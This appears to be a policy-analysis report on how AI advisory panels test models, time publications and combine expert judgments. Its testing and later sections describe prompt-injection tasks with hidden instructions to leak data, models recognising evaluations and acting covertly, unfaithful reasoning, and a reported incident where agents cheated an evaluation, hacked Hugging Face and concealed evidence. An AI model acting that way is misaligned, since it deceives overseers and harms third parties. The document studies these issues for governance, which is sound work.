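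The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and said the scores were not their primary focus. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which gave two AI models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were harmless requests, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. Some requests were vague, so a careless agent might send a document to someone with the same name as the intended recipient.

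The agents worked with simulated tools so that they couldn't do real damage. Human annotators read the record of each attempt and marked it as a pass or a fail. The institutes also had two other AI models judge the same attempts, to test whether a model can replace a human judge. Models can't yet do this reliably. One disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

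One of the tested models passed between about 33% and 57% of its tasks, depending on the language, and the other between about 14% and 35%. Agents failed tasks by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing harmless tasks or, with the vague requests, by being unable to operate their tools. In English, they failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A more competent model could therefore score higher without being any more careful, and an official could easily misreport the scores as showing that agents behave safely less than half the time.

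The languages are also hard to compare. The institutes ran each model only once per language, and with 156 tasks a score of 46% has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way, even before counting translation errors and inconsistent scoring. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which could make the tool fail. Some annotators marked every doubtful case as a pass or a fail, while others preferred "not applicable". The published formula divides the passes by all the tasks, so an annotator who often chose "not applicable" would have lowered a model's score without judging it any less safe.

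The cybersecurity part of the exercise, which the British institute led, gives an idea of how much a single run can mislead. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two other models ten attempts at each of a series of hacking puzzles. In one set of 79 puzzles, one model had mixed results on 39, solving each on some attempts and failing on others. The other model had mixed results on 45. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so it would have been worth running the fraud tasks five times.

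Published accounts can also mislead readers. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse when testers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account of the same work, names Model F instead. Somebody probably swapped the letters. The institutes didn't publish the models' real names, so a panel can't find out which account is right by testing the models itself.

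A panel should also be careful about treating the exercise as nine separate confirmations. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on phishing and impersonation, and Canada translated and annotated, but neither has a documented role in running a model in any of the three exercises. The records don't show whether the two countries wanted this arrangement. Either way, a mistake in how Singapore ran the main fraud tests would have affected every country's results.

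### The evidence dilemma

In November 2026, sixteen months after the Vancouver meeting, Adan and colleagues could find no later joint exercise. Careful testing is slow, so the evidence policymakers need may arrive too late to act on. In its July report, the UN panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", citing the International AI Safety Report.

Whether a government should act early depends partly on which mistakes it could undo. A parliament can repeal a useless reporting rule, but a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. There is also little evidence about remedies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted over 40 types of governance instruments, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. A minister who acts early may therefore be guessing both how serious a risk is and whether the policy will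 reduce it.

The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes ways to get better evidence sooner, such as running more realistic tests and monitoring models after release. Realistic test environments are expensive to build, and few organisations have paid for them. Monitoring depends on data that the companies hold.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

The panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The measure comes from the research organisation METR, which defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

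If this length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over a delay of *t* months. An annual report's delay reaches 12 months just before the next report replaces it. Over those 12 months, the length grows by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four months and by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven. A chart in the panel's report gives a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024, which corresponds to a factor of about 6.

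This delay is measured from publication, but the evidence is older than the report. The benchmark scores in the panel's July report stop in the spring of 2026. Still, most readers will open an annual report before its year is over, and halfway through the year the factor is only 1.8 to 2.8.

An eightfold increase in task length doesn't mean that AI has become eight times as dangerous. METR's tasks come from software engineering and research, so its measure is of little use for judging whether a chatbot is harming children. Even for cyberattacks, the danger also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and what it tends to do. The danger can also rise in jumps, since a model that almost breaks into a network does little damage but a slightly better one may do a lot.

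Other measures of ability give different growth factors. According to the panel, scores on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. That is a factor of less than four, and scores can't rise much further because the scale ends at 100%.

A panel can still use the calculation to decide which sentences in its report need a date. Statements about what AI can't yet do are the most likely to become outdated. A finding that companies control access to their models will probably still be true when the next edition comes out.

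### Annual reports, interim updates and briefs

An annual report suits subjects on which evidence builds up slowly. On jobs, for example, the UN panel found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. A few more weeks would not have resolved this discrepancy. The panel's first comprehensive report will follow in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

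The International AI Safety Report added two shorter "key updates" between its first full edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The update on models' abilities came out in October 2025, and the one on safeguards came out in November. They cut the longest wait between publications from about a year to eight and a half months. Spacing them evenly would have cut it to about four months, although an update on safeguards doesn't replace one on abilities.

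A thematic brief can be even faster because it covers one subject and has no fixed date. The table applies the panel's doubling times to each case.

| Delay | Example | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 days | OpenAI's incident report to the UN brief | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 8.5 months | First Safety Report to its first key update | 2.3 times | 4.4 times |
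| 12 months | One annual report to the next | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 16 months | Joint exercise of July 2025 to November 2026 | 4.9 times | 16 times |

Briefs take attention from the rest of the agenda. The Hugging Face breach took priority over the UN panel's planned briefs on the environment and child safety. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel took up this incident before any other. The obvious answer is that governments were already talking about it. That is a good reason for an advisory body to write quickly, but a body that always follows the news will neglect harms that build up without a dramatic incident.

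### The timing of the first UN brief

OpenAI published its full report on the breach on 26 August 2026, and the UN panel released its brief 26 days later, on 21 September. The agents' activity had run from May to July, so governments received the panel's analysis at least seven weeks after the activity ended. At least half of that delay came before OpenAI's report, and a panel that relies on a company's disclosures can do little to shorten that part.

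Twenty-six days is quick for 40 experts spread around the world. The panel didn't have to run any tests because it could work from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and from an independent investigation by METR, which presumably relied on records that OpenAI let it see.

To get the brief out in time, the panel published it as an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for a text that its editors have not yet gone through. The label doesn't show whether scientists outside the panel checked the draft, and skipping that check would be much more serious than skipping the editing. The panel has promised to post updated versions on the same page and keep the earlier ones listed there, so readers will be able to compare them.

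The panel's publications show small signs of haste. Its web page gives the brief's title in two different forms, and the press release repeats part of a member's quotation. These slips are harmless, and editing doesn't catch everything. According to the summary of the panel's finished July report, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in a later chapter the figure is roughly 60%, covers only the United States, and starts from 1940.

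Tucker and colleagues found an inconsistency in the brief that another reader might have caught. The brief includes a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind. Yet the panel later writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. An editor could have fixed the wording in an afternoon, but editing would not have resolved the critics' larger objection that the panel treats corporate misconduct as a fault in the model.

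The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI seems to have hurried its brief more because of the UN calendar than because of the pace of the technology. At the panel's own doubling times, task lengths would have grown by only 10% to 19% during another month of review. But the panel released the brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, and Bengio addressed the Security Council two days later. Another month of review would have delayed the release until late October, after the leaders had left.

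An organiser can plan for this by working back from the meeting date. Much of the brief explains how training can give an AI model goals that its developers didn't intend, and the panel could have drafted that part before OpenAI's report came out. The panel could also have recruited outside reviewers in August and given them a week in September to review the sections on the breach.

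## How experts discuss and reach a decision

After gathering evidence, an advisory body has to combine dozens of opinions into something it can publish, and its decision rule can change the conclusion. The same five expert estimates can lead it to tell a minister that a risk is 5% or nearly 18%, depending on how the chair combines them. A vote among three experts who all think a danger is absent can even produce the conclusion that it is present.

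### Ways to adopt a finding

Under unanimity, a panel adopts a finding only if every member agrees to it. Governments find a unanimous warning hard to dismiss, particularly when known sceptics have signed it. But one member who is stubborn, or whose employer dislikes the finding, can block what 39 colleagues accept. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, a philosophical paper on how groups combine opinions, warn that a group that needs such broad agreement would usually be "unable to get anything done". A panel with a deadline is more likely to rewrite the finding until nobody objects, which leaves the minister with a sentence too vague to use.

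Consensus without objection, as in the EU's silence procedure, is easier to reach because a text passes unless somebody objects. Members can accept wording they wouldn't have chosen, which leaves more time for important disagreements. But silence is hard to interpret. A member may say nothing because she agrees, because she hasn't read the draft, or because she doesn't want to argue with the famous professor who wrote it. A chair can guard against misreading silence by asking each member by name about the few sentences that a government is likely to act on.

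A majority vote settles any yes-or-no question unless there is a tie, and no single member can hold up the rest. FDA committees vote on medicines this way. But the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. If a panel has 11 optimists and 10 pessimists, replacing one optimist with a pessimist reverses the finding, even though the evidence is the same. Publishing the count helps, because a minister should treat a vote of 21 to 19 very differently from one of 39 to 1.

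Some panels let the chair hear from all the members and then write the conclusions alone. This is quick, and the conclusions usually fit together because one person wrote them. But the report also carries the names of the other members, even though it may mostly reflect the chair's opinion, and a chair with a well-known position may unknowingly favor arguments that support it. List and Pettit suggest letting members appeal if enough of them think the person in charge has misused that power. On an AI panel, for example, any five members might be able to force a vote on a sentence.

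Consensus without objection is probably the best default for a body that describes the science, provided members can record a dissent. The UN panel chose something close to this in Madrid. Consensus works less well for questions about how likely something is, because experts who agree that "the risk is significant" may mean anything from a 1% to a 60% chance.

### Structured elicitation

In structured elicitation, a facilitator collects each expert's judgement separately, usually as a probability, and combines the answers by a set procedure. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed in the 1950s. The experts first answer the question privately and give their reasons. The facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their answers. They repeat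 this for two or three rounds, or until the answers stop changing.

Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can disagree with a Turing Award winner without risking her career, and the winner can change his mind without embarrassment. The typical failure is false agreement. An expert who sees that her estimate of 60% is far from everyone else's may move towards the group because she feels exposed, even if nobody has given her a new argument. The facilitator should therefore keep the first-round answers and ask everyone who changed their answer which argument persuaded them.

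Delphi usually counts all experts equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The facilitator writes perhaps 10 or 20 questions from the experts' own field, to which she knows the answers and they don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. The facilitator then scores two things:

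- **Calibration:** how well the expert's stated probabilities match the results. Over 20 questions, the true value should fall outside a good expert's range about twice.
- **Information:** how narrow the ranges are. An expert who gives enormous ranges will seldom be wrong but isn't much help.

She multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and experts with very poor calibration get a weight of zero. Then she uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the real question.

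Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, whatever their reputation, which makes it attractive for a panel whose members are all confident. It fails when the test questions don't resemble the question the panel has to answer. Engineers estimating how often a type of valve breaks can be tested on past failures, but experts on loss of control have few past cases to be tested on. Someone who can predict next month's benchmark scores may have no special insight into whether humanity will still control AI in 2060.

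With any of these methods, a single probability also doesn't show how much the expert knows. One expert may say 5% because she has strong evidence that the risk is small, and another because he has almost no evidence and 5% felt about right. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes an easy remedy, which is for policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the outcome will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. If the experts answer "weak" to both, the government probably needs more research rather than another round of discussion.

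### Combining five probabilities

In a hypothetical meeting, five experts estimate the probability of a serious AI accident within ten years at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, and the chair wants one number.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle of the five answers | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Fifth root of the product of the odds, converted back to a probability | 7.7% |
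| Plain average | (1 + 2 + 5 + 20 + 60) ÷ 5 | 17.6% |

The geometric mean is taken over the odds of the event, which are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The five answers become odds of 1/99, 1/49, 1/19, 1/4 and 3/2. Their product is 1/245,784, and the fifth root of that is about 1/12. Odds of 1 to 12 mean one chance in 13, or about 7.7%.

The median is a good choice if the chair suspects some answers are mistakes or exaggerations. If the most worried expert said 99% instead of 60%, the median would still be 5%. That is a drawback if the worried expert knows something the others don't. The median can also jump when the membership changes. A sixth expert who said 20% would raise it from 5% to 12.5%.

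The plain average makes sense if one of the five experts probably has the right picture and the chair can't tell which one. Each picture then has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the overall probability is the average of the five answers. The average also suits a minister who is comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected damage, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 60% should weigh heavily in that comparison. But the most worried expert contributes 12 of the 17.6 percentage points, so a chair who uses the average should have some confidence in that person.

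The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have seen roughly the same evidence and differ mainly because each has misjudged it a little. A move from 1% to 2% affects it about as much as a move from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds. It also works well with new evidence. If the experts learn something that triples everyone's odds, the geometric mean triples too, and the pooled probability rises to 20% whether the chair pools the answers before or after the news. With the plain average, the result is 39% if the chair pools first and 29% if the experts update first.

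The geometric mean is too sensitive to very small estimates. If the least worried expert said 0.01% instead of 1%, the result would fall from 7.7% to 3.2%, while the plain average would hardly change. If any expert said zero, the result would be zero.

None of the three methods is right for every case, so the chair should choose one before seeing the answers. Otherwise, she could more than triple the panel's estimate just by changing the formula. The panel should also publish all five answers when they are this far apart. A minister who sees only 7.7% will probably assume that the experts put the risk at about 8%, although none of them did.

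### When majorities contradict each other

In another invented example, a panel of three experts has to judge whether an AI system could escape human control. They agree that this requires the same three conditions the UN panel uses: a misaligned goal (one the developers didn't intend), the capability to pursue it, and a permissive environment, such as a network with weak safeguards. Each expert thinks a different two of the three conditions are met.

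| | Misaligned goal? | Capability? | Permissive environment? | All three present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expert B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert has reasoned correctly. But if the panel votes on every column, it will report that each of the three conditions is present, and it will also report unanimously that they are not all present.

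List and Pettit describe the same pattern in a company whose employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Most employees think the danger is serious, most think the guard would work, and most think the sacrifice is bearable. But each employee rejects one of these premises, so they all vote against the sacrifice. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts with several judges, where it can decide whether a defendant is liable.

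A different voting rule doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet all of the following conditions at once:

- It works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- It treats all members equally.
- It treats all the propositions in the same way.
- It always gives the group a set of judgements that answers every question, contains no contradiction and includes everything that follows from it.

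A panel that answers linked questions therefore has to give something up, and the chair can at least choose what.

The chair could let the panel vote only on the three conditions and derive the conclusion from the results. This makes the reasoning clear and suits a panel whose members have thought harder about the separate conditions than about the whole. In the example, however, the panel would announce a danger that none of its members believes in. Members would also have a reason to vote tactically. Expert A, who thinks there is no danger, could vote against the capability as well, and the panel would then reach her conclusion.

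If the panel votes only on the conclusion, its members will agree with what it publishes but have no shared reason for it. An agency that wants to prevent the danger then won't know which condition to work on.

A third option is to require a larger majority and leave some questions open. For *k* linked propositions, List and Pettit report that the panel avoids contradictions if it adopts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. The example has four propositions, so a statement needs the support of more than three-quarters of the panel, or at least 31 of 40 members. Fewer than a quarter of the members then reject any one adopted statement. Even if the panel adopts four, those who reject at least one can't make up the whole panel, so somebody must accept all four. Since no rational member accepts a contradiction, the four statements must be consistent. With only three experts,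 all of them must agree, so the panel would report that the three conditions are not all present and leave each condition open.

Discussion can also remove the contradiction, even if the experts don't end up agreeing. If Expert A came to share B's doubts about the capability, a majority would reject that condition and the panel's answers would be consistent. More generally, majority voting gives consistent answers if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, for each statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. Experts who differ only in how worried they are will often line up like this, but experts from three specialities who each doubt a different condition may not.

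Asking for probabilities reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose each expert gives 90% to each of the two conditions she accepts and 10% to the one she doubts, and treats the three as independent. Each expert then puts the chance that all three hold at about 8%. But if the chair first averages the answers for each condition, every condition gets about 63%, and multiplying the three averages gives about 25%.

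A chair should therefore ask members about both the conditions and the conclusion, and compare the answers before anyone drafts the report. In this example, the panel could truthfully write that for each condition, most members think it is present, but that no member thinks all three are, and that they disagree about which one is missing. An agency could use this to decide where to look first.

### Whether debate brings AI experts together

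These methods all start from the opinions experts hold at the end of a discussion. Many panel organisers hope the discussion itself will narrow the experts' differences. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, has tested this twice on the risks of AI.

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters took part in four stages over four months. About half were experts on particular risks, and the others were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants had incentives to predict accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's predictions. The organisers hoped to combine experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill into good shared estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

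*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's forecasts about AI, which stayed far apart. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of human extinction from AI at 3%, while the median superforecaster put them at 2.13% and 0.38%.

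Critics suggested that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough, so the institute organised a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. They asked both groups for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reported the results in 2024.

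Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the long-term risk.

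| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small change in the concerned group's forecasts was due in large part to outside events. Six members lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited policy responses to AI as their reason. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians were starting to pay attention.

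The final ranges also show why it would be awkward to give a minister one number for a divided panel. The mean of all 22 forecasts is about 12%, but the median is 2.2%. The median is halfway between the forecasts of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group, so it depends entirely on two people who were each unusual in their own group.

The study's participants don't represent AI experts in general. Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because they disagreed with each other, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group. An ordinary panel would have more people with moderate views, who might be easier to persuade. Still, it is discouraging that so much careful discussion had so little effect.

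### What the 2026 surveys found

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Because the panel doesn't include organised debates, it can show whether opinions change without them.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, nine months after first doing so. On the scale it used, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, presumably because both were watching the same technology improve.

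Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. But one point on this scale is the difference between electricity and agriculture, so a person could change their mind quite a lot and still be among that 74%.

The experts and superforecasters also gave similar forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional on nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

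On one question about harm, the superforecasters are now more pessimistic than the experts. In the next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the public 35%. This doesn't settle the 2022 dispute, which was about extinction, because a person can expect an AI-run power grid to fail and kill people and still think that humanity will survive the century.

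The experts' estimates of larger catastrophes depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would improve. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A panel that asks only for the overall risk will therefore mix up disagreement about the speed of progress with disagreement about its dangers. Asking for an estimate under each scenario takes a few more minutes and keeps the two disagreements separate.

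The institute's experience also shows how easily a survey of experts can go wrong. In 2025 it asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid progress" best described AI. It then presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. If rapid progress had a 23% chance and everyone would recognise it when it came, the share choosing it would end up near either 0% or 100%. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that readers pointed out the mistake and the institute revised its report. An advisory body should get an outsider to check its questions before the experts answer them, because afterwards it can correct only how it describes the results.

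### Why views hardly moved

Participants in the adversarial collaboration could summarise their opponents' arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. This is some evidence against the most obvious explanation for their disagreement, that the two sides didn't understand each other.

Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The concerned group cared most about research on alignment, meaning how to make AI pursue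 the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking by real systems. Evidence that persuades one group may therefore have little effect on the other.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the organisers asked how likely a wider set of terrible outcomes was over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, the median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

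The two groups differed on timing because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that humans, a more intelligent species, had driven many large mammals to extinction. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start with identical assumptions, know each other's probabilities, and know that everyone else is rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the doubtful condition is the one about identical starting assumptions. Two experts on a panel can each reason well and never agree, because they started from different assumptions and eight weeks of discussion gave them little new evidence.

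Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. They think participants in the 2022 tournament behaved like people looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and that this was easier when a forecast was less likely to embarrass them, since nobody will check a forecast for 2100 during the forecaster's career. Consistent with this, the people most convinced of the risk from AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term.

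This pattern also limits what Cooke's method can do for AI panels. A facilitator can test experts only on questions that have answers or soon will, and the experts and superforecasters often agreed on short-term developments. One exception was the date an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts predicted for 2030 and the superforecasters for 2035. AI systems first reached a gold-medal score in 2025, so the experts were closer, but one question about a mathematics contest is a poor basis for deciding whose view of extinction should count for more.

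Loyalty to a group may also influence experts' views. For both sides, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, since trusted colleagues who change their minds have probably learned something. The finding still suggests that a panel member will find it hard to change position alone, and that collecting answers privately, as in Delphi, is worth the effort.

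AI experts may be no more stubborn than other scholars. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried the method, found that about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of the last group said they had learned the conditions under which each side was right. A meeting on AI can realistically aim for the same result, and the chair can help by asking each side what it would expect to see by a given date if it were wrong.

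People who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree about what to do. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. If a panel is allowed to recommend policy, its chair could ask members early on which precautions they would support, given their own estimates of the risk. If the sceptics and the worried members name the same precaution, the panel can recommend it without first agreeing on a probability.

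## The technical questions on which experts still disagree

Once a panel agrees on a precaution, it still needs to know when to apply it, which often depends on technical questions that AI experts have not settled. In late 2026, the panels were considering four such questions: whether officials can trust safety tests, what the year's incidents show about loss of control, how fast AI is improving, and whether the computing power used to train a model indicates how dangerous it is.

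### Whether models behave differently in tests

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it will afterwards. A model that can tell a test from ordinary work, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, might behave well in the test and badly later.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Across random pairings of one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at this.

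There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), trained OpenAI's model o3 not to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also produced more statements that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement would disappear outside the laboratory.

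Evaluators can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how complete this reasoning is. They added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in a model's written reasoning therefore learns fairly little. The reasoning could become even less informative if developers reward models for reasoning that looks good.

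*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors, calls such behaviour "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". It warns that a model that recognises a test may understate its harmful abilities or conceal that its goals differ from its developers'. It adds that companies increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, so their staff may struggle to check their own oversight systems.

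A more confident expert can answer that tests still catch a lot of bad behaviour, which they wouldn't if models recognised every test and acted on it. This is true, but evaluators don't know how many cases they miss. The best reply to the worried experts is that a bad result remains informative even if models recognise some tests, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake a working attack on a computer system. A panel can therefore largely trust evidence that a model has a dangerous ability and be more careful with evidence that it doesn't.

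Some invented numbers illustrate how much more careful a regulator should be about trusting a pass if models can recognise safety tests. Suppose one in ten new models is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. If a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do. The test then catches only 45% of them, so a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. If they always recognise it, the chance stays at 10% after a pass.

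The most useful evidence would come from comparing how often the same model misbehaves on similar tasks in tests and in real use. If the rates were about equal, the worried side would have to moderate its position. Companies have the records to do this, although they would need to protect their users' privacy. Another option is to have one team deliberately build a hidden flaw into a model and ask other teams to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of four teams found the flaw, and the team that failed was the only one that could use the model but not inspect its inner workings or training data. Many outside evaluators have the same limited access, so a panel should ask what access the testers had before it relies on their result.

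### What the 2026 incidents show about loss of control

In its September brief on the Hugging Face breach, the UN panel distinguished between two ways an AI system can fail, according to quotations in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, and engineers can often reduce such errors by making it more competent. The other failure is misalignment, in which a capable system's actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with what its user intended. Better planning doesn't fix misalignment and may make it worse, because the system becomes better at pursuing the wrong goal.

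The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI regards the breach as a documented case of misalignment. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's press release for the brief, Bengio said that the three conditions for loss of control (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment) had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Critics accept some of these conditions more readily than others.

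The agents' capability is the least controversial issue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes in its summary of the brief that no human directed the individual steps of the attack. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already given reason to expect this level of skill. One of the independent investigators was still surprised, and called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *the hugging face attack surprised me*. Both can be right if the investigator was surprised by what the agents chose to do with their skill, which ability tests don't measure.

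Experts disagree much more about whether the agents had a misaligned goal. The panel says the agents pursued a goal their developers had not assigned, which was to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, responding to OpenAI's first account in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, wrote that the system was following instructions and "just trying to cheat on a test", and had not set any high-level goal for itself. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, made a similar objection in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She thinks words like "rogue" and "loss of human control" lead people to confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function (the formula that scores an AI during training) on a task the AI was told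 to do.

These positions are closer than they sound. The panel explains misaligned goals partly by reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, and Khlaaf describes roughly the same thing. They disagree about how far the problem extends. OpenAI can rewrite a single badly written reward function, but if current training methods regularly produce goals like this, as the panel suspects, correcting them one at a time will not be enough. The concealment is some evidence for the panel's view, because nobody asks a test-taker to hide how it got its answers. A critic can reply that hiding the evidence also protects the score, so the agents needed no further goal.

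OpenAI has moved towards the panel's reading. It first treated the breach mainly as a security issue, but its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the breach to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This support is weaker than it looks, because a company under investigation may prefer to discuss its models' behaviour rather than its managers' decisions.

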